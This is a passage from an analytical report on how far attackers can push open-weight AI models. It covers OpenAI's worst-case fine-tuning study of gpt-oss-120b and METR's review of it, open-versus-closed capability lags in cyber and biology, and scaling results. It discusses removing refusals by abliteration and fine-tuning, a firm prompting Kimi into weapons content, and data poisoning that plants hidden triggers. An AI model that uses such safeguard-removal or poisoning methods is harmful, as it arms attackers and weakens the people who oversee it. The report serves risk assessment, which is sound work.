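The study gives a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, despite the words "worst-case" in its title, and it lists several things such an attacker might do better. The training data was fairly small and covered the necessary skills unevenly. The cyber version, for instance, had plenty of practice on codes and ciphers but none on previously unknown flaws in real software. The software around the model was also simple. Other researchers have had better results with systems that track progress and hand parts of a task to separate agents.

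OpenAI is also unsure whether its methods added as much knowledge as further pretraining might, especially if that pretraining included the material it had filtered out. Reinforcement learning mainly improves how a model reasons and acts, but many harmful tasks depend on knowing a wide range of facts.

OpenAI's advantage over most attackers, by contrast, biases the test toward overestimating what they could achieve. The study can't show whether this error is larger than the opposite one, because OpenAI ran one set of methods on one model and didn't vary the budget.

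Test scores don't capture some of what makes a model useful to an attacker. The paper mentions how easy the model is to train and run, and how often it makes things up. OpenAI found that the released gpt-oss-120b, without web access, answered 78 percent of short factual questions in one test incorrectly. A novice who can't tell which answers are wrong would get less from it than an expert would.

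### What METR found, and what it could not see

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise its methods: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR published its own account, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text.

METR's review was narrow. OpenAI asked for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It also commented before seeing any results for gpt-oss-120b, which gave OpenAI the chance to improve the main experiment but meant that METR was reviewing an early draft and a trial run of the same methods on o4-mini.

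METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. METR reports that OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR's own table lists eight as implemented, and METR classed one more as partly addressed. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, 11 of which it acted on.

Several of METR's points concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which, according to METR, o3 had not already passed the expert mark. (On Tacit Knowledge, o3 had passed the 63 percent mark but not the 80 percent one.) ProtocolQA therefore seemed the test most likely to decide whether a model counted as High, and METR wanted to be sure it worked. An earlier version had overstated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added training material on laboratory errors, which METR had asked for, and built TroubleshootingBench as a second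 check.

OpenAI turned down three recommendations that reviewers had marked as highly urgent, and explained why:

- A reviewer wanted it to let the model make several attempts and keep the best one, across all the tests. OpenAI replied that it had already tried this in part and expected little from doing it everywhere.
- Another suggestion was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it on the grounds that no other test gave the same information.
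- The third was to measure how much an open model could add by filling in wherever a closed model refuses. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions in most of its tests, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

That last reply is correct about the tests OpenAI had, but it does not resolve the reviewer's concern. An attacker might use a strong closed model for the innocent parts of a project and a weaker open one for the parts the closed model refuses. Tests made up of harmless questions cannot measure how much combining the two would help.

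METR's main unresolved complaint was about the High threshold, because OpenAI has not published the scores at which it would classify a model as High. OpenAI first told METR that it decides holistically, weighing test results along with threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them, or how it registered them.

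Outsiders can see from the published scores that tuned gpt-oss-120b usually trails o3. But the conclusion that gpt-oss-120b is below High depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 is below High, and outsiders can't repeat that judgement without knowing the criteria. OpenAI also wanted to release gpt-oss-120b. That isn't evidence that its verdict was wrong, but it is a good reason to want the thresholds published.

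METR says that OpenAI's review of its text did not change any conclusions. METR did make one material cut at OpenAI's request. It removed a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The comparison was part of METR's description of how OpenAI responded on the thresholds, the subject where METR was least satisfied.

METR also points out that a biology start-up might retrain an open model extensively for legitimate work and then publish the result. An attacker who started from that version might need to spend very little of their own money. The study's threat model doesn't include this route.

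### How the results have aged

The study's general statements about cyber skill were out of date within months. In August 2025 the study reported that every model evaluated up to then was meaningfully below High. OpenAI later also rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, below High, but said it expected models to cross that threshold in the near future. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February 2026, six months after the study, covers the first launch that the company treated as High in cyber. By then it was also treating its recent models as High in biology.

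Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Irregular, an outside security company, reports in its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex that the model did well on single, well-defined tasks but completed none of the scenarios in a test of longer operations. Irregular interprets the High label as a precaution that early warning signs can trigger. The model was still weak at long-range planning, much as gpt-oss-120b had been, although the two tests differ and their scores can't be compared.

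A result of "below o3" means much less for a model released in 2026 than it did for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's closed models have moved well past o3, and the open models in the study have newer successors that it didn't test. The findings about gpt-oss-120b itself hold up better because its weights haven't changed since 2025, though newer software around the model might get more out of it. The researchers expected their conclusions to become outdated, writing that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

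## How do altered open-weight models compare with helpful-only closed models now?

In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months on most published measures. Nearly all of those measures come from unaltered models. Published tests rarely compare an altered open-weight model with a closed model that also complies with harmful requests, so assessors have to infer the answer from related comparisons. Their answer depends heavily on which version of the closed model they use.

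### Which closed model is the right comparison?

In a hypothetical example, an open-weight model correctly answers 55 percent of a set of hazardous questions once its refusals are removed, and 62 percent after it is also trained in the domain. An assessor could compare the 62 percent with the score of any of four versions of the same closed model.

| Version of the closed model | Its score | The domain-trained open model appears to be |
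|---|---|---|
| Public version | 30% | 32 points ahead |
| Outer filters off, trained refusals still in place | 64% | 2 points behind |
| Helpful-only version | 70% | 8 points behind |
| Helpful-only version with the same domain training | 78% | 16 points behind |

The open model is the same in every row, so the 48-point swing comes entirely from the choice of closed version.

The public version of a closed model is a suitable comparison for questions about access. Most people can use only what the developer allows, and for them a weaker open model may be more useful than a stronger closed one. Hugging Face faced this problem when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into its servers. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, guardrails on advanced closed models such as Claude Opus blocked Hugging Face's attempts at reverse engineering,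 so it used open-weight models to help investigate.

The public version of a closed model is a poor choice for comparing skill because it can refuse many of the test questions. Two closed models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions in some of SecureBio's biology tests, so SecureBio compares models on scores corrected for refusals.

Government testers often use a version of a closed model that falls between the public and helpful-only versions. CAISI, for example, switched off only the closed models' outer filters. If those models still refused more often than the open ones, the tests understated the closed models' lead.

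A helpful-only version removes that problem, but it still isn't a like-for-like match for an open model that has had domain training. Let O and C be the scores of the open and closed models once both comply, and let d be the gain that domain training gives the open model. The closed model's lead is C − O. If only the open model gets the extra training, the measured lead is

C − (O + d) = (C − O) − d,

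which is too small by d. In the example, a lead of 15 points shrinks to 8.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss-120b with o3 was uneven in this way, but gpt-oss-120b usually scored lower anyway. Such a comparison could mislead if the open model scored higher, because the closed model might still do better with the same domain training.

### What RAND found in biology

In a 2026 study, RAND, a US research organisation, examined how capable open-weight models are in biology and how hard it is to remove their safeguards. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said in an interview with RAND that the capabilities of the models her team tested were "quite comparable to those of frontier models" and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thinks many capable actors could obtain a strong open-weight model and remove its refusals.

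The interview includes no model names, test names or scores, so it's hard to know how much to rely on the phrase "quite comparable." Two models that score about the same on an easy test may differ widely on a hard one. It's also unclear from the interview whether RAND compared the open models with public or helpful-only versions of the closed ones, and whether it measured ability before or after removing the safeguards.

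Abliteration may not be trivial for the largest models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes it as uncertain at frontier scale and, in many cases, damaging to the model.

Guerra called getting information from a model one small step on a long path to an attack, with technical, practical and motivational barriers throughout. She said the whole path is very hard to test, so her team and others rely on snapshots of parts of it.

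Crimson Flare's *Avoiding Total Abliteration* (August 2026) covers altered models in chemistry and biology. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026), the report concludes that models without safeguards could give malicious actors easier access to sensitive knowledge, but its findings don't show that an inexperienced person could make a working weapon with AI alone. The article gives no model names or scores.

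SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that closed models were only around four months ahead of open ones, and that the strongest guardrails against risky biology questions were concentrated in a few highly capable closed models. It concludes that strict guardrails on closed models offer little practical security if people can freely download capable and permissive open models. But the four months seems to refer to general capability, and the lead on biology tasks could be longer or shorter.

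### How long is the lag?

The most detailed measurements are of cyber attack capability. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) first public analysis of the subject, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

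AISI ran each open model through its tests, looked for closed models with similar results, and counted the months between release dates. One group of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of code does, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four difficulty levels. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight tasks were at expert level, so the match at that level is based on very little data.

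The other group used simulated computer networks, in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack on its own. AISI estimates that the main simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier in cyber when it came out. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than the headline range on long attacks.

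AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether models get stuck because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of what they're doing during a long task.

Refusals barely affected the open models' scores. V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and AISI tried again. Versions with their refusals removed would therefore probably have scored about the same. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do.

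The open models were cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if the model's failures were random, but not if it always failed at the same step.

AISI warns that its results cover only cyber attack and that readers can't draw inferences from them about other capabilities.

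The research group Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models in general had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, so index points don't convert into months at a fixed rate.

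A single model is also hard to place on the timeline. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5). But Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wide enough to include GPT-5.5. The closed model o3, which OpenAI compared gpt-oss against, scored 147.3, so Kimi K2.6 had probably overtaken it without any malicious fine-tuning.

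Studies disagree on whether open-weight models lag further behind closed models in cyber than they do in general. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar in cyber to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag in cyber, at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026, compared with a general lag of four months in May. Both may be right, since the two teams tested different models on different tasks.

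In CAISI's scores, the gap between GLM-5.2 and three closed models with their outer filters off also varies widely by type of test.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in public software projects | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
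| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hard capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for known browser flaws | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

All four models score near the maximum on GPQA Diamond, so their scores can't differ much. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 trails by 19 to 38 points. CAISI built that test and hasn't published it, so any developer is unlikely to have trained a model on the answers. A study like RAND's could find open models "quite comparable" or far behind, depending on which kind of test it used.

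*SWE-Bench Verified* is public, and the gap on it is smaller than on PortBench. That fits *How far behind are open models*, which compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because the people who run them may reach open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve a degraded version.

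### A dated example

Assessors can turn a lag into a rough forecast. OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cyber on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Adding AISI's range gives

5 February 2026 + 4 months = 5 June 2026,

5 February 2026 + 7 months = 5 September 2026.

On this estimate, an open-weight model with similar cyber ability should have appeared between June and September 2026.

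GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June and matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short tasks. That match isn't independent evidence for the forecast, because AISI partly used it to get the four-month figure. CAISI's tests are a better check. On those tests, GLM-5.2 was level in cyber with Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. On AISI's main simulated network, however, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 only as far as step 11 and then stalled.

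A stronger open model followed within the forecast window. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it network access.

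With only one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts.

Kimi K3 was further behind at building exploits. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2 and, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an average of 76.2 percent for the leading US models. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code they like on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models managed it on an average of 20. (CAISI had given GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 21.4 percent two weeks earlier, so a difference of a few points between reports may come from how the testers ran the benchmark.)

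Epoch's October estimate for GLM-5.3 leads to a similar conclusion. Counting back six to seven months from 16 October gives mid-March to mid-April 2026, after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. If Epoch counts back from the release of GLM-5.3 instead, the date is earlier and may be close to February. In another October report, Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

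By autumn 2026, open-weight models had probably caught up with GPT-5.3-Codex on short cyber tasks, but the evidence on long attacks is less clear. Matching GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't show that a model has reached High, because OpenAI applied that label as a precaution, without having shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had the abilities it describes. An open model that matches GPT-5.3-Codex may still be some way below the threshold.

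The forecast also assumes that the lag stays the same. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would make those jumps between August and November. In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading US models.

The Decoder suggests one reason open models might lag further in cyber than in other areas. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, called distillation, and a US government adviser has accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so training data gathered this way would contain few answers to such requests. This explanation fits Kimi K3's scores, but it depends on an allegation, and other differences in training could produce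 the same pattern.

All these dates are for models as released. Removing refusals would hardly change them, since neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 refused to work on exploits. Domain training could make them earlier, although Wallace and colleagues found that it added little to the cyber scores of gpt-oss-120b.

AISI measured its range of four to seven months on cyber tasks, and its data don't show that biology follows the same schedule. If it did, the same calculation would give November 2025 to February 2026 for biology, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High there in July 2025. Refusals also matter more in biology, so the date for a model as released could be quite different from the date for an altered one.

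AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Whether a few months is enough depends on the defender. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

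### The tests that are missing

None of the AISI or CAISI scores comes from an altered model, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 first appeared four days before the weights were due. The lack of altered-model scores matters less in cyber, because the open models complied anyway. Their lag behind closed models is a reasonable first estimate for versions with refusals removed, but not for versions with extra cyber training. In biology, released models refuse more, so scores for unaltered models are a much poorer guide to what altered ones can do.

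Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed comes closer to what assessors need, but they would also need a helpful-only closed model's score on the same tasks to make the comparison.

Reports of alarming output can't substitute for a direct comparison between altered open-weight models and helpful-only closed ones. CBS News describes how Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting Kimi 2.6 to produce material on terrorism, cyber attacks and biological weapons. Mindgard used prompts and didn't change the weights. The episode suggests that the model would comply, but the CBS account doesn't establish whether the model's answers were correct or how a closed model would have performed.

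Altered models are plentiful, but none of the evaluations described here covers an altered version of Kimi K3, Meta's Muse Glimmer, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro or Mistral Large 4, and none reports that a developer has repeated OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning on a newer model. Such tests may exist privately or in less prominent publications. But developers rarely followed the evaluation practices that Paskov and colleagues propose, so it wouldn't be surprising if few had tried.

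## How does reachable capability change with the size of the starting model?

Larger open-weight models generally know more about dangerous fields than smaller ones, and removing their refusals barely changes that knowledge. In the most complete published comparison, scores on a biology test rose from about 55 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters to about 85 percent for one with 405 billion. These scores are lower bounds on what fine-tuning could reach, because the researchers removed refusals but added no domain training. There is much less evidence on how much domain training would add at each size.

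### Knowledge and compliance from 1 to 405 billion parameters

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, compared models of different sizes in their Safety Gap study of compliance and knowledge, published in July 2025. They tested Meta's Llama-3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion.

They removed refusals in more than one way. For each Llama model, the table gives the biology results for the altered version that complied most often (B stands for billion parameters). The last column is that version's multiple-choice accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate.

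| Model | Accuracy as released | Accuracy after removal | Compliance as released | Compliance after removal | Product after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 56% | 2% | 67% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 66% | 3% | 85% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 74% | 0% | 98% | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 82% | 39% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 82% | 18% | 99% | 0.81 |
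| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.68 |

In these versions, accuracy changed by at most one point, while compliance rose to at least 67 percent. Dombrowski and colleagues give 95 percent as the top compliance rate, but their detailed results for the 8B and 70B models are slightly higher.

The product of accuracy and compliance more than doubles between the 1B model and Llama 3.3 70B, but knowledge accounts for only about half of that growth. Accuracy and compliance each rise by a factor of roughly 1.5. Compliance rises that much because the altered 1B model still failed to comply with a third of the requests. Some of those failures may have been poor answers rather than refusals, because the team graded compliance with StrongREJECT, which also gives lower scores to vague answers.

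More persistent attempts can probably make small models comply too. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that all 21 open-weight models in their main test became largely compliant, whatever their size, while keeping most of their general ability. Those models had at most about 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tested refusals and general ability, not domain training. If compliance can approach 100 percent at any size, knowledge is the part of the product that size limits.

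Knowledge rose with size, but by less at each step. Each doubling in size added 6 or 7 points in biology between 1B and 3B, but less than one point between Llama 3.1 70B and 405B. This may be partly because a model that already scores 83 percent has little room to improve. On the chemistry and cyber questions, where Llama 3.1 70B scored only 67 and 56 percent, the 405B model scored 6 points higher on each.

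The drop in the last column at 405B is misleading. FAR.AI's software couldn't alter a model that large on the team's eight high-end chips, so the team fine-tuned a compressed copy using a separate set-up. The method that produced the highest compliance in every other Llama model didn't yield a good version of this one. Among versions that the team fine-tuned to comply, the product rises at every step: 0.33 at 1B, then 0.47, 0.53, 0.66 (for Llama 3.1 70B) and 0.68 at 405B.

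Still, attackers would face the same difficulty, because larger models take more equipment to alter and run. Someone with a single home graphics card can't load a 405B model, so they may get more out of an altered 8B one.

Fine-tuning also reduced the quality of the models' written answers, which multiple-choice scores don't measure. Dombrowski and colleagues gave the models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model grade the written answers. Scores typically fell by 10 to 30 points after fine-tuning, with smaller losses in larger models. In the versions fine-tuned to comply, the 1B model dropped from 80 to 58 percent and the 405B model from 97 to 92. Refusals can be removed without this loss, but where it occurs, it adds to the disadvantage of starting with a small model and isn't included in the product of accuracy and compliance.

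### Why a wider safety gap can mislead

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger in both families. They measure the gap as the altered model's product minus the released model's product, so it also widens if larger models refuse more before anyone alters them, even if the altered versions are no more capable.

As released, the smaller Qwen-2.5 models already complied with about three quarters of the harmful biology requests, so fine-tuning had little refusal left to remove.

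| Qwen-2.5 model | Compliance as released | Product as released | Product after removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 74% | 0.38 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1.5B | 75% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 7B | 43% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 20% | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 72B | 21% | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The gap between the altered and released models' scores widened by 0.55 from 1.5B to 72B parameters. About 60 percent of the increase came from the larger released models refusing more, and about 40 percent from the larger altered models scoring higher. At 0.5B the gap is slightly negative because every altered version scored lower than the original on this measure.

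The gap between a model's scores before and after its refusal training is removed shows how much that training is holding back. The score after removal is the better estimate of the capability ceiling, and it rises with size in Qwen-2.5 much as it does in Llama-3. Two models can have the same ceiling but very different gaps. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same after removal, but as released, Llama 3.1 70B complied with twice as many requests as Llama 3.3 70B.

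### Correcting for lucky guesses

Lucky guesses, which are right a quarter of the time with four options, make weak models look better informed than they are. The usual correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks one at random. If a is its measured accuracy and k is the share of questions it actually knows, then

a = k + (1 − k) × 0.25,

and so

k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75.

Correcting for guessing turns an accuracy of 55 percent into a score of 0.40, and 85 percent into 0.80. The weaker model loses 15 points and the stronger one only 5, because the weaker model guessed on more questions.

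To isolate the effect of knowledge, suppose that the smallest and largest Llama models both comply with 95 percent of requests after removal. The measured rates were lower, at most 67 and 80 percent.

| Measure | 1B | 405B | Larger model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.5 times |
| Accuracy × 95% compliance | 0.52 | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| Accuracy corrected for guessing | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2 times |
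| Corrected accuracy × 95% compliance | 0.38 | 0.76 | 2 times |

Correcting for random guessing raises the larger model's advantage from about one and a half times to double. The correction matters more in chemistry and cyber, where the 1B model's scores of 40 and 36 percent were close to chance. The corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.15 for the 1B model and 0.64 and 0.49 for the 405B model, so the larger model scores more than three times as high in each field.

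A twofold advantage on single questions also compounds over a longer project. If we again assume independent errors, the chance of five useful answers in a row would be under 1 percent (0.38⁵) with the small model and about 25 percent (0.76⁵) with the large one.

The correction is rough because a model can improve its odds by ruling out one or two options, or by using clues in how the test-writers phrased them. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is the correct one in 42 percent of the biology questions in WMDP, the benchmark that FAR.AI used. A small Google model, Gemma 2B, answered 172 of the questions correctly in every possible ordering of the options. For 39 of those, it also picked the right option in every ordering when it was given the options without the question.

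If always choosing the longest option scores 42 percent, that may be a fairer floor than 25 percent. Replacing 0.25 with 0.42 in the formula gives 0.22 for the 1B model and 0.74 for the 405B model, a ratio of more than three. This is an extreme case because it assumes that both models choose the longest option on every question where they would otherwise guess. The true ratio for biology is hard to determine, but it is probably higher than the ratio of the raw scores.

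### The models differ in more than size

The Llama models behind these figures come from three releases, so they differ in more than parameter count. The 1B and 3B models are from Llama 3.2, the 8B and 405B models are from Llama 3.1, and the 70B model in FAR.AI's charts is from Llama 3.3.

The smallest models also get part of their ability from larger ones. According to *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta made the 1B and 3B models by cutting parts out of the 8B model, then trained them partly on outputs from the 8B and 70B models, because a small model can learn more from such outputs than from scratch. A 1B model trained without that help might have scored lower, which would make the effect of size look bigger.

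A starting model's capability also depends on how much it was trained. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 1B*, lists 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens, or up to about 7,300 tokens per parameter. A model of the same size trained on less data would presumably be weaker.

One way to reduce these problems is to look only at Llama 3.1, which the study covers at three sizes.

| Llama 3.1 model | Biology | Biology, corrected for guessing | Chemistry | Cyber |
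|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 73% | 0.64 | 53% | 46% |
| 70B | 83% | 0.77 | 67% | 56% |
| 405B | 85% | 0.80 | 73% | 62% |

Larger models still have more knowledge here, but the difference is smaller. A fiftyfold increase in parameters raises corrected biology knowledge by a quarter, whereas this knowledge doubles across the whole Llama range. Much of that doubling therefore depends on the two smallest models, which Meta built differently from the others.

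Qwen-2.5 offers another check because all five models belong to the same release. Their biology scores as released rise from 51 percent at 0.5B to 84 percent at 72B, and are close to Llama's at 7B to 8B and at 70B to 72B. The similar curves from two developers are reassuring, but Alibaba may have trained its different sizes on different amounts or mixtures of data, and Dombrowski and colleagues say they would need to test more families before concluding that the pattern is general.

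The two Llama 70B models are the same size but come from different releases. They scored within a point of each other in biology but differed a good deal in how often they refused. This fits the idea that size matters more for knowledge than for willingness, but it is only one pair of models from one developer.

To measure the effect of size alone, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same data in the same way. The result would still depend on whether each model got the same amount of data or an amount suited to its size. For a risk assessor choosing between existing models, a comparison that mixes size with other differences may be good enough, because an attacker also has to choose among models as developers made them. It is less useful for predicting how dangerous a new 8B model will be.

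### From refusal removal to the ceiling

The Safety Gap scores leave out what a model could do after domain training, with better tools, or after many attempts. Let s(N) be the score of a model of size N after refusal removal, and g(N) the most that further work could add within a given budget. The ceiling is then

C(N) = s(N) + g(N),

and the large model's lead over the small one is

C(large) − C(small) = [s(large) − s(small)] + [g(large) − g(small)].

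Dombrowski and colleagues measured the first bracket, the large model's lead before domain training. The second bracket, the difference between the two models' gains from that training, could be positive or negative. To illustrate with invented gains, if domain training adds 20 points to a 1B model that starts at 55 percent and 5 points to a 405B model that starts at 85 percent, the large model's lead shrinks from 30 points to 15. If training instead adds 5 points to the small model and 10 to the large one, the lead grows to 35.

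Fine-tuning could plausibly improve either small or large models more. A small model has more left to learn, and a test with a maximum score leaves a large model less room to improve. But a larger model may learn more from the same material, though this depends partly on whether fine-tuning can add abilities the starting model lacks.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that in one dangerous field, further training narrowed the gap to a closed model by about 25 percent for an 8B Llama model and about 39 percent for a 70B one. Both models' refusals had already been removed, so these gains don't include the effect of removing them.

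The 8B model may have gained more points from training than the 70B model, even though it closed only 25 percent of its gap to the closed model and the 70B model closed 39 percent. The percentages are shares of different gaps, and the 8B model's gap is larger if it starts further behind. For example, with invented starting scores of 20 for the 8B model and 50 for the 70B model, and 80 for the closed model, the 8B model would gain 15 points and the 70B model about 12.

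| Model | Score before training | Gap to the closed model | Share closed | Points gained | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 20 | 60 | 25% | 15 | 35 |
| 70B | 50 | 30 | 39% | 12 | 62 |

In this example, the smaller model gains more points, and the larger model's lead shrinks from 30 points to 27. More generally, the 8B model gains more points whenever its starting gap is more than about 1.6 times the 70B model's. If the larger model starts ahead, it also finishes ahead, because its gap is smaller and it closes a larger share of that gap.

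The evidence for a trend with size is also thin. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested four models from three families, and the two Llama models come from different releases. On a second measure, which the researchers found less reliable, the 70B Llama model closed 62 percent of the gap and a 27B model from another family closed 34 percent. On both measures, the 70B model did better than the smaller models for which they report figures. This suggests a trend with size, but it doesn't establish how the gain changes from one size to the next, or whether the same would happen in biology or cyber attack.

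### Do larger models pick up harmful behaviour faster?

Before the Safety Gap study, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) examined a related question in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They compared how 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, responded to data poisoning, which means putting harmful examples into a model's training data. On average, larger models learned harmful behaviour from such data more quickly than smaller ones.

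The link with model size was clearest for complying with harmful requests, where it was statistically significant throughout training. For political bias, it became significant only in the later stages. For a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, the trend was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

In Google's Gemma 2 series, larger versions seemed to learn harmful behaviour more slowly, the opposite of the overall trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation could be the cause. The pattern may also arise because the smallest Gemma 2 model is unusually easy to corrupt, rather than because the larger ones are unusually robust. Without Gemma 2, the link with model size was statistically significant for nearly every behaviour and stage of training.

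The researchers offer two explanations for the general trend. Larger models may learn more from each example, harmful or not, or their safety training may be easier to undo. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers suggest checking whether larger models' advantage is greater for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour.

The scoring may be a third reason. Bowen and colleagues also used StrongREJECT to score responses to harmful requests. A large model that starts complying can write a better answer than a small one, so its score may rise further even if both lost their refusals at the same speed.

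A later experiment found that larger models were neither clearly easier nor clearly harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, a similar number of harmful documents was enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour, producing gibberish after a particular phrase. This held even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Their fine-tuning experiments didn't compare sizes.

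The two findings are compatible. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training, while Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text, which diluted the harmful examples. If larger models learn more from each harmful example, that could roughly cancel the dilution.

How quickly a model learns to comply probably matters little for the capability ceiling. It affects the cost of removing refusals, which is already low. Speed would matter more if larger models also picked up dangerous skills faster, because an attacker could then get more capability from a large model on the same budget. Bowen and colleagues measured changes in behaviour, so their results don't show whether larger models learn such skills faster.

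### Which size comparisons are missing?

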